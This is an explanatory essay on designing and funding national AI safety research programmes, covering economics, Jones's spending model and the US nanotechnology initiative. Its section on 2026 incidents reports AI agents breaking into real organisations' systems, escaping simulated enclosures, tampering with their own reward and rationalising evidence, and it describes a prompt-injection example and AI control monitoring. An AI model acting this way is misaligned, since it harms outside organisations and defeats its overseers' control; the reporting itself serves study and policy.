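# National research programmes for AI safety: how they are designed and funded, and whether the model fits

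## What a national research programme for AI safety would be

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or acting against their operators' intentions. Private companies do much of it, and universities, non-profits and a few government bodies do the rest. Governments have organised research in other fields on a national scale. The United States, for example, put astronauts on the Moon through the Apollo programme, paid for much of the sequencing of the human genome, and has run long coordinated efforts in nanotechnology and quantum technology. A national research programme for AI safety would organise research on the risks of AI in a similar way.

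### Four features of a programme

A national research programme is publicly funded research that runs for several years and has a stated purpose, its own budget or budget line, and a coordinating body.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a programme for the United States with three aims: learning why large models develop abilities that nobody predicted, protecting AI hardware and model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft and tampering, and preparing for a world with many AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, for instance by running code or browsing the web. The White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major American funder of basic research, would set priorities and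 survey progress every year. The NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would jointly lead a consortium of agencies, companies and universities.

The memo gives less detail on money and time. The only item it prices in full is a fellowship for young researchers, at about $40 million a year including the grants its fellows would hand out. For the rest, Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could begin under existing law by redirecting 5 to 10% of their current AI research funds, but concedes that this would mean a smaller start. The fellowship would be sure to survive a change of staff only if Congress authorised and funded it by name. This limitation matters because an agency can move redirected money back the following year, and a doctoral student who takes up a safety problem will work on it for longer than that.

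Unlike a research programme, a regulator makes or enforces rules. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over attacks that its agents had carried out, and asked the court to stop the conduct and award damages, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A victory would change what OpenAI may do, but it would not show how to build an agent that stays within its instructions.

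Testing is closer to research and more easily confused with it. A testing service applies the methods it has to a particular model and reports the results, while a research programme has to develop the methods that testers lack. One organisation can do both, as the UK AI Security Institute does. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute tests the most powerful models before release and that the British government promised it a further £120 million in October 2026.

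A national programme also differs from ordinary science funding because someone is accountable for whether its projects together cover the problem. A general funder such as the NSF picks strong proposals from across the sciences, and some of them will concern AI safety, but nobody there has that responsibility.

### Forms a programme can take

Governments have used five main forms:

- In a coordinated programme, several agencies keep their own budgets and follow a shared plan, as American agencies do in nanotechnology.
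- A single-mission project, such as Apollo, has one leadership and one defined goal.
- A state institute employs researchers directly and gives them a standing remit.
- Under open grants, a funder publishes the questions it cares about and outside researchers compete with proposals of their own.
- In a directed programme, a manager chooses a technical goal, hires teams to pursue it and can cut off the ones that stall, which is how DARPA works.

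Real programmes mix these. Kraprayoon would choose the instrument by how mature the technology is. Fundamental questions would get small, fast NSF grants. Where engineers can set clear milestones, as with secure facilities for large training runs, the government could set up focused research organisations (temporary teams built around one technical goal) or make advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that does not yet exist). DARPA and its counterpart in the intelligence agencies, IARPA, would fund the riskier projects with uses in national security.

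### The incidents of 2026

Proposals like this one existed before the summer of 2026, but they became pressing then because AI agents under test repeatedly broke into the systems of real organisations.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent whose owner it could not identify. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 30 July Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, from one of its own tests.

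Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI halted training again in late September, within hours of disclosing that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond what anyone had asked of them (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, and OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report on KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier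 AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Some of these failures call for better routine precautions rather than research. Anthropic traces its three July incidents to a misconfigured test environment with an open internet connection, which can be fixed by closing the connection. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. The companies also have an interest in presenting their failures as the whole field's problem, as OpenAI did in its response to the California lawsuit.

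An open connection explains how the models reached real systems but not why they attacked them, and the companies admit they don't know enough about that. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and called the subject "unsettled science". According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, OpenAI is keeping the training of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) off the internet partly because of the current state of alignment research. OpenAI is therefore restricting its own main business partly because the research is not good enough, which seems to me hard to dismiss given what the delays cost.

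### What AI safety research covers

Alignment research is the part of AI safety research that aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. One example is Anthropic's attempt to explain the July incidents. Its researchers suspected reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to collect the reward in training without doing the task. To test this, they trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) in which cheating was possible. They then ran the model through simulated hacking exercises, in which a second model faked the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated outside companies. It would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. So cheating in training can cause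 this kind of behaviour. It is less certain that it caused the July incidents, and Anthropic claims only that flawed environments were probably part of the cause.

Some funders define alignment more broadly. Britain's Alignment Project, a grant scheme, covers work on systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and on ways of stopping systems that do, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* page. Many researchers call the second kind of work AI control. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents is an example, and it takes substantial computing power, which the company estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

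Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and it is encoded in numbers that nobody can simply read. After the July incidents, Anthropic wanted to know whether its models had realised that they were on the real internet, or had noticed the signs and explained them away. A record of the models' actions cannot show which happened, so the researchers are also inspecting the models' internal states.

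Evaluation measures what models can do and what they tend to do. Anthropic's pre-release checks now include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A well-behaved model should give up and report the problem, while a model with the fault seen in the summer would look for a solution outside the exercise.

Robustness means that a system keeps behaving properly when its inputs are strange or hostile. For example, if a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, a robust assistant ignores the instruction. Kraprayoon lists frontier systems' vulnerability to this kind of manipulation among the reasons for a federal effort.

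In misuse, the danger comes from the user, and the model may be working perfectly. Anthropic's released models run behind classifiers, automatic filters that check what goes into and comes out of Claude and block prohibited requests, such as requests to write malware. The models in the incidents were run without these filters so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. While the testers were studying the risk of misuse, a different risk appeared.

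Researchers who study AI's effects on society look for harms that a test of a single model would miss. If many banks use the same model to trade, an error in it affects all of them at once. The UK AI Security Institute selected 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, according to its *Grants* page.

These branches are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic attributed its incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment faults. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards, the safety reports published with its models. Its pre-release evaluations still had not indicated misalignment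 this severe, and interpretability may help to explain it. A programme that gave each branch its own budget and committee would have trouble funding an inquiry into incidents like these.

### Who does the research now

The companies that build frontier models are best placed to study them. Anthropic could run its experiment on reward hacking because it owned the model, the 80 flawed environments and the computing power. Companies share some of their tools and findings. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presents Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, and the findings of a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models.

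Non-profits do part of the checking. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a small research group, after the Hugging Face breach, and that Redwood concluded the agents had been chasing a score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. In October, Redwood and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which the company had allowed them to examine. Transluce, another evaluator, reported that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

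Universities have much of the talent. Kraprayoon says the critical expertise is in universities, startups and the leading AI companies more than in traditional government laboratories. Academic groups can work on theory and on models with public weights, but they seldom have internal access to the newest systems. State institutes such as Britain's fall between universities and companies, since their staff are publicly employed and companies give them access for testing.

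Outsiders can learn only some of what happens inside AI companies. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If the figure is right, researchers could not get even a simple count of the failures until a state began to investigate.

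## Why governments would pay for AI safety research, and how much

A company that finds a way to make AI systems safer pays for all the work, but much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. Economists call such knowledge a public good because any number of people can use it without using it up, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) applies this idea to AI safety research and argues that developers need help to supply enough of it.

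### Why companies would do too little

Suppose a company could spend $50 million to develop a test that reliably shows whether a model is deceiving its users. If the company publishes the method, its rivals can use it almost free. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals' models stay as dangerous as before. Either way, the company weighs the $50 million against only its own gain, so it will turn down some projects whose total benefit to everyone would far exceed their cost.

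The harms also fall mostly on outsiders. Courts normally deal with this by making a company pay for the damage it does. Trout points out that this does not fully work for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A company worth $500 billion that might cause $5 trillion of damage has a financial reason to worry about only a tenth of it.

Competition adds to the problem. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, described the race between AI companies to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves them all worse off. Each company reasons that the others will carry on whatever it does, and that it may be more careful than they are, so it carries on too. The events of 2026 only partly fit this account. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their training, even though doing so put them at a real disadvantage, but they paused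 for weeks rather than years, and only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

The people at risk from AI can't easily fund safety research themselves, because millions of strangers would have to agree on what research to buy and how to split the cost. A government can tax them and buy the research on their behalf.

The government could make AI companies pay for safety research instead of funding it itself. Trout proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, priced according to the risk, and using the revenue to top up whatever they choose to spend on shared safety research. Jones suggests a possible tax on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to fund safety research. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) focuses on investors instead. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, hedge funds and private equity firms manage about $33 trillion. The paper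 compares 1% of that, $330 billion, with the $46 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023, but concedes that the two figures are not comparable. Buying shares in a careful company does not pay for research, and an investor gains from research only to the extent that it protects the company's value.

Safety knowledge crosses borders as easily as it passes between companies, so any government has some reason to wait for another to pay for the research. The United States has less reason to wait than most, because many of the leading companies are American and it can act on the findings.

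### What companies pay for anyway

Customers often do buy safety, contrary to the argument so far. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It came out of safety research in 2017, but the industry took it over because it also made chatbots much more useful. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on 323 documented events, counts 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Public grants for ordinary RLHF today would mostly pay for work that companies would do anyway, which economists call crowding out.

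Companies have similar reasons to protect their model weights from theft and to stop strangers from hijacking an assistant with hidden instructions, since a bank, for example, won't buy an assistant that leaks its customers' data.

AI companies' commitment to safety research is weaker where the benefit is years away. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, but disbanded it in May 2024, after its two leaders left. The team was working on a problem for future products, and the computing power it was promised was also useful for current ones.

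Theoretical work has also lost support. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, was one of the field's original subjects. Its oldest institution, MIRI, stopped technical research in 2024 to work on communications and policy. Donors had already become less interested in the subject because experiments on real language models seemed more informative. Neglect by companies is therefore not enough reason for a government to fund a subject, since some neglected subjects are unpromising.

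Interpretability falls between these cases. The *Genealogy* records only about $1 million of grants specifically for it, yet papers in its narrower, mechanistic branch rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. AI companies and ordinary university budgets probably paid for that work. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups of various kinds. A government that wanted to add something would have to look for questions that companies avoid, starting with research that might embarrass them. A company gains little from inventing a better way for a regulator to prove that its model is unsafe. It also has little reason to study harms that arise only when many companies' models interact.

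### How much is being spent

Any estimate of current spending depends on incomplete records. For governments, the *Genealogy* lists $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million for ARIA (a British agency that funds speculative research), $36.5 million for Canada, $20 million for the American NSF and $19.7 million for Australia. These come to about $309 million up to June 2026. The *Genealogy* counts only sums with a traceable primary source and date, so the total omits spending that governments have not itemised. But it may overstate research spending, because an institute's budget also pays for testing.

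It looks doubtful that government money exceeds philanthropy in 2026, although the author concludes that it moved ahead around 2023. The table leaves out donors' annual totals to avoid double counting, so it misses grants that a foundation has not listed separately. It records about $335 million from all sources for the two and a half years to June 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders on the forum LessWrong, points to much larger sums.

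According to the digest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest funder and will more than double its AI safety grants in 2026. The digest covers only the grants on the foundation's public list, and its author does not know how much goes unlisted. The digest's 2026 estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is $354 million. The author got this figure by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. This method is fragile because one large gift or a change in what Longview counts would distort the result. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million this year, though some of that will go to other causes such as animal welfare.

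Spending by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, is easier to measure. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the fund's 2025 AI grants at $34 million. The author read the websites of all 89 organisations the fund recommended, then assigned each to one or two causes.

The large unknown is how much the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a big stake in OpenAI, will spend on AI safety. It has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm done by AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The foundation had announced $130 million of grants by the time of the LessWrong digest and planned to give $1 billion in 2026, but this covers all its causes, including the life sciences. Even without the foundation, philanthropists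 are probably spending several hundred million dollars on AI safety this year.

There is no good estimate of what companies spend on safety, because they don't publish the figure and it is hard to say which staff to count. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* tried to count people instead of dollars. It relied on a guess at what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety at organisations that do non-technical work. A reader objected that the count included Google DeepMind but left out comparable teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

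Salaries are also only part of what companies spend on safety, because safety experiments use computing power that could have served customers or improved the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the choice between these uses. If a good deal of safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, slowing capability research gives that progress more time, and extra computing power for safety adds relatively little. In that case, a company's safety budget could grow without much effect on safety.

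Estimates of how safety spending compares with spending on AI development vary enormously. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on a community wiki, puts global safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and spending on AI capabilities at more than $100 billion, a ratio of roughly 1 to 100 or 1 to 150. Another page on the same wiki, *Safety Research & Resources*, puts safety spending at $250 million to $400 million, and also quotes a ratio of 1 to 10,000 from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's ratio appears to compare everything companies spend on building advanced AI with about $10 million of public safety research. It is not a sound description of the field today, since the same page lists $100 million for the British institute alone.

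The *International AI Safety Report* has better figures for spending on AI development, though they are already old. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, and the Stargate data-centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. If safety spending is about $1 billion a year, Stargate's average is 125 times as large. This ratio exaggerates the gap in research effort, since Stargate's money goes to buildings and chips while most safety money probably goes to people, but the gap is still very wide.

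Safety's share of AI publications isn't settled either, because it depends on whether RLHF still counts as safety research. In the *Genealogy*'s figures for 2025, RLHF and mechanistic interpretability together have almost four times as many papers as mechanistic interpretability alone. Anyone who quotes a share should say whether it includes RLHF.

### How much would be worth spending

Jones has tried to work out what spending would be justified, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). By existential risk he means a chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The agencies use a figure of about $10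 million, and Jones applies it to AI:

$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000 per person

A typical American would therefore pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of dying from AI, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, this is roughly 5% of GDP a year. This amount does not include any value placed on future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general, without appealing to the distant future.

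The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and no amount of research is sure to do that. Jones therefore builds a model in which a person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the best division, the last dollar does as much good in one use as in the other, which gives:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers, with η at 0.01 and δ at 1%. He values a remaining life at $10 million, which is about 180 times annual consumption per person, so V is about 180. The product of η, δ and V is 0.018, so s is a little under 1.8% of GDP.

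To go further he has to assume how the risk responds to spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending, x, can remove at most a fraction φ of this risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. How quickly spending reduces the risk, α, depends on an assumption about how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP. In the baseline, the danger arrives once, after ten years. The starting risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part. In Jones's slides from August 2025, this cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

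The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
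| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future population of today's size also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, such as a starting risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Jones told Gilson that the right amount was at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He ends his slides more modestly, saying that a third of 1%, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. Both figures cover everything that reduces the risk, not just research. Jones's examples include slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research.

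Everything depends on how far spending lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. In the model, the best amount is zero when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to remove the removable part, in years of income. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If ξ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the product is 0.6 and the best amount is nothing at all. So whether a year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk or a tenth of it makes the difference between spending 7.2% of GDP and spending nothing, and no experiment on AI safety research comes close to telling these apart.

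The model also seems to contain a mistake. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers everyone's risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. On Jones's own assumptions, the spending costs more than three times what it achieves, and even the first dollars, which are the most effective, return less than half their cost. Yet the optimal spending in the model is more than a year and a half's GDP over the decade, apparently because the equation includes ten years of spending as a loss of only one year's consumption. If all ten years count, T drops out of the test above, the baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount is zero. The averages from the simulations must be too high for the same reason.

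This does not rule out a research programme, because the baseline is pessimistic about small budgets. It assumes that the first billion dollars would be only slightly more effective, per dollar, than the average over a year's whole GDP, but a sensible funder would start with the best ideas. A simpler calculation is more useful. A programme costing $1 billion would cost each of about 340 million Americans roughly $3. At $10 million a life, it would pay for itself if it lowered each person's chance of being killed by AI by 3 in 10 million, for instance from 1% to 0.99997%. Nobody can prove that a particular programme would achieve this, but the reduction needed is so small that a budget of a few billion dollars is much easier to defend than one of $310 billion.

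### Whether public money adds research

Government funding adds no research if companies cut their own by the same amount in response, or if it only raises pay for the same researchers doing the same work. Economists have studied both possibilities in other fields.

The best evidence on how government research funding affects private research spending comes from defence. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) compares the two across industries in OECD countries and across individual firms in France. Because governments may favour industries that are already growing, the paper relies on changes in government funding predicted from defence research, which depends less on an industry's commercial prospects. When government funding rose by 10%, private research spending in the same industry or firm rose by 5 to 6%. ITIF (2019), an American think tank, took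 a lower figure of 4.3% from the November 2019 version of the paper, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

Studies of smaller schemes are less encouraging. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, cites work by the economist Scott Wallsten, who found that American small businesses that won research grants used them largely in place of other money and did little or no additional research.

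It is unclear whether AI safety would follow the defence pattern. Defence ministries buy aircraft and radar as well as research, so a firm that invests alongside them can hope for a large contract later. No government buys alignment in this way. Public research could still lead companies to spend more, for instance by producing a monitoring method that they then pay to adapt. But nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on safety research, so outsiders could not convert a 5% increase into a sum of money.

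Total spending on research can rise without increasing the amount of research done. Romer points out that spending on researchers is their number multiplied by their average pay, so if the number is fixed, a larger budget can only raise pay. Goolsbee (1998) tested this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, using American survey data on the wages of scientists and engineers. He found that federal research spending raised their pay significantly, and estimated that the usual measures of how well research policy works may therefore be 30 to 50% too high.

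Romer reports that federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If a laboratory spent its whole budget on physicists and that budget grew by 11%, it could afford only about 4.5% more of them. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no similar gain. This counts against a general boom in engineering as the explanation for the rise in pay.

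The studies by Moretti and Goolsbee are compatible. Moretti and colleagues measured research spending in money, so part of the increase they found could have gone on higher pay. Not all of it can have, because they also found that the extra private research made firms more productive. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reach a favourable conclusion about civilian research too. They examined the significant changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War and estimated returns of 140 to 210%. That is a strong argument for public research in general, but productivity is a poor measure of success for a programme meant to prevent disasters.

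Goolsbee's finding is the more worrying one for AI safety, because the field has few experienced specialists. If a government doubled its AI safety research budget in a year, much of the money would go to outbidding companies and non-profits for people who already work on the problem. Moving a researcher from a company to a public institute would not increase the number of researchers, though it might still be worth paying for if the researcher could then publish more freely.

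On the other hand, a machine-learning engineer can become a safety researcher much faster than a law graduate can become a physicist. The number of interpretability papers grew from 34 to 657 in five years, which would have been impossible if the supply of researchers were fixed. Goolsbee's crowding out might even be welcome here, because some of the firms outside the government's programmes that had to pay more for researchers would be developing more capable AI. But the companies' budgets are so much larger that a safety programme would hardly change what they pay for engineers in general. It would mainly raise pay for the few people who already know the field, including the experienced supervisors newcomers most need.

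Romer would address a shortage by paying for training, though he warns that universities respond slowly. The number of American undergraduate degrees in computer science was about the same at the end of the personal computer and internet booms as at the start. Foreign students responded faster. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American citizens earning doctorates in science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Fellowships like the one Kraprayoon proposes would therefore do more to relieve the shortage if foreign researchers could hold them and stay in the country afterwards.

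Money for computing power is less likely to end up in salaries. Romer considers equipment in general and concludes that a government wanting more of it should pay for it directly. The distinction mattered little when he wrote, since equipment took only 5 to 7% of university research spending. Experiments on large AI models need far more equipment, so a programme could begin by buying computing time for existing researchers and expand its salary budget as new ones finish their training.

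## Programmes that coordinate many agencies: nanotechnology and quantum technology

A government that wants a national research programme can give the work to one agency or persuade several to cooperate. Since 2001, the United States has used the National Nanotechnology Initiative to persuade agencies to cooperate on nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is the control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, where familiar materials can behave in new ways. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Products of nanotechnology include modern computer chips and the fatty particles that made some COVID-19 vaccines possible.

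### How the nanotechnology programme works

The programme grew out of informal meetings that began in November 1996, when staff from several agencies started comparing their research plans, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. President Clinton turned their plans into a national initiative in his 2001 budget, and Congress gave eight agencies $464 million for nanotechnology that year. By the time Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* in 2003, the agencies were already doing much of what it required.

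The Act put the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, in charge of planning. In practice, a subcommittee with a representative from each agency does the work, meeting at least once a month. It writes a strategic plan every few years and proposes a coordinated budget to the White House budget office. Congress also told the council to find subjects that the agencies were neglecting and to "address such research areas", but gave it no money for this.

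A small coordination office supports the subcommittee. It prepares the plans and reports, runs the website, and deals with universities and companies. In 2013 it cost $3.0 million, about 0.2% of government spending on nanotechnology. The agencies pay for it roughly in proportion to their nanotechnology budgets. Five of them supplied about 95% of the money, which leaves the office poorly placed to criticise them.

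The most useful product of this coordination may be the table the council publishes each year, which shows total federal spending on nanotechnology, broken down by agency and purpose. The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), puts the total for 2024 at $2.25 billion. The programme has no central fund. Each agency settles its own budget with the White House and Congress, and the council adds up the amounts afterwards.

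Such a table lets outsiders see who pays for what, but a change in the figures may reflect only a change in what agencies count. NASA's nanotechnology spending appears to have risen from $19 million in 2015 to $80 million in 2024, but at least part of the increase is work in its science directorate that NASA had not previously reported. The council's chart of total spending also leaves out $2.9 billion in supplementary funds that a biomedical agency received in 2020, more than the rest of the programme spent that year.

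Two outside bodies review the programme. One is an advisory panel. Since 2004, presidents have given this role to PCAST, a council of scientists and executives who advise the White House. The other is the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science. Congress asked the Academies for a full evaluation every three years, which was later changed to every four.

### What coordination could and could not do

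The subcommittee cannot move money between agencies. Each agency funds projects that serve its own mission and decides how much to spend on them, as the National Research Council's *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013) explains. (The council carried out the National Academies' reviews at the time.)

Even Congress had less influence over the budget than the Act suggests. In the American system, an authorisation sets out what Congress intends to spend, and an agency gets the money only if Congress later appropriates it. The Act authorised $3.68 billion for five agencies over four years. The Congressional Research Service's funding figures show what those agencies actually had for nanotechnology:

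| Agency | Authorised, 2005–2008 | Actual, 2005–2008 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $1,734 million | $1,492 million | 86% |
| Department of Energy | $1,459 million | $920 million | 63% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $307 million | $330 million | 107% |
| NASA | $154 million | $132 million | 86% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $25 million | $31 million | 126% |
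| Total | $3,679 million | $2,905 million | 79% |

Agencies that the Act did not fund, chiefly the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), spent another $2.6 billion in those years, almost half of the programme's total. The authorisations ran out in 2008, and every attempt to renew them up to 2015 failed. Annual spending still kept rising, to $1.9 billion in 2010, and after a dip it reached $2.25 billion in 2024. Agencies evidently paid for nanotechnology because it served their own purposes.

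This also means a shared plan does not protect research if the agency sponsoring it loses interest or money. The president's request for 2026 would cut the NSF's nanotechnology spending by two-thirds, from $404 million to $131 million, and raise the Pentagon's by 9%.

Coordination worked best when agencies divided up a specific job. From 2011 the programme set up five "signature initiatives", and the National Research Council compared their progress. In the manufacturing initiative, NIST took carbon nanomaterials, the NSF took optical materials and the Agriculture Department took materials made from wood fibre. They agreed to form research consortia within two years, demonstrate working processes within four, and get manufacturers to adopt them within eight. A staff member from the coordination office kept them in frequent contact. The Council's committee called the collaboration exemplary.

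The solar energy initiative had a larger proposed budget for 2013, $112 million compared with $84 million for manufacturing. It also had a precise target of making silicon cells with 28% efficiency, when the best so far had reached 25%. But the official who represented it before the committee knew of no cooperation between agencies apart from one joint call for proposals. The committee thought it impractical for the subcommittee to manage the entire nanotechnology portfolio, and wanted joint planning to concentrate on these narrower initiatives.

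PCAST complained in 2010 that the subcommittee's members were too junior to make decisions for their agencies, and wanted senior officials to attend instead. The 2013 committee sympathised but doubted that senior officials would have the time. It also valued the expertise that long-serving members had built up. Any committee of agencies probably has to choose between members who can commit money and members who know the subject.

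The programme's shared laboratories are among its clearest successes. They let university and company researchers use equipment that few could afford alone, and the Energy Department's laboratories charge nothing if the results are publishable. But the agencies built their laboratories separately, and in 2013 the National Research Council found that agencies had no clear way to coordinate what equipment they had or how outsiders could get access to it. Twenty-four years into the programme, the National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* found that the country still had no single source of information on its nanotechnology facilities, and recommended that the coordination office compile one.

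### What the official reviews are worth

The two most recent reviews disagree about whether to keep the 2003 Act. PCAST's *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) credits the programme with a large part in making the United States a leader in the field, but recommends ending or substantially revising the Act while keeping the subcommittee. Agencies now tend to ask for better batteries or quantum computers and let researchers decide whether to use nanotechnology, so PCAST sees less need for a special law. The National Academies replied in 2025 that this was the wrong time to end the Act, and proposed rebuilding the programme around shared equipment and the staff who run it. That proposal is not surprising, because the government had asked the Academies' committee to study equipment and staff in particular.

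Neither review shows how much of the progress would have happened without the programme. *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025), the National Academies' announcement of the later review, compares about $40 billion of federal investment from 2002 to 2022 with almost $1 trillion in revenue at nanotechnology companies. But revenue is not profit, and chipmakers had strong reasons to shrink their transistors whether or not agencies coordinated their work. Even if the research was an excellent investment, the agencies might have funded most of it separately. The reviews' evidence for the value of coordination is mostly examples and expert judgement.

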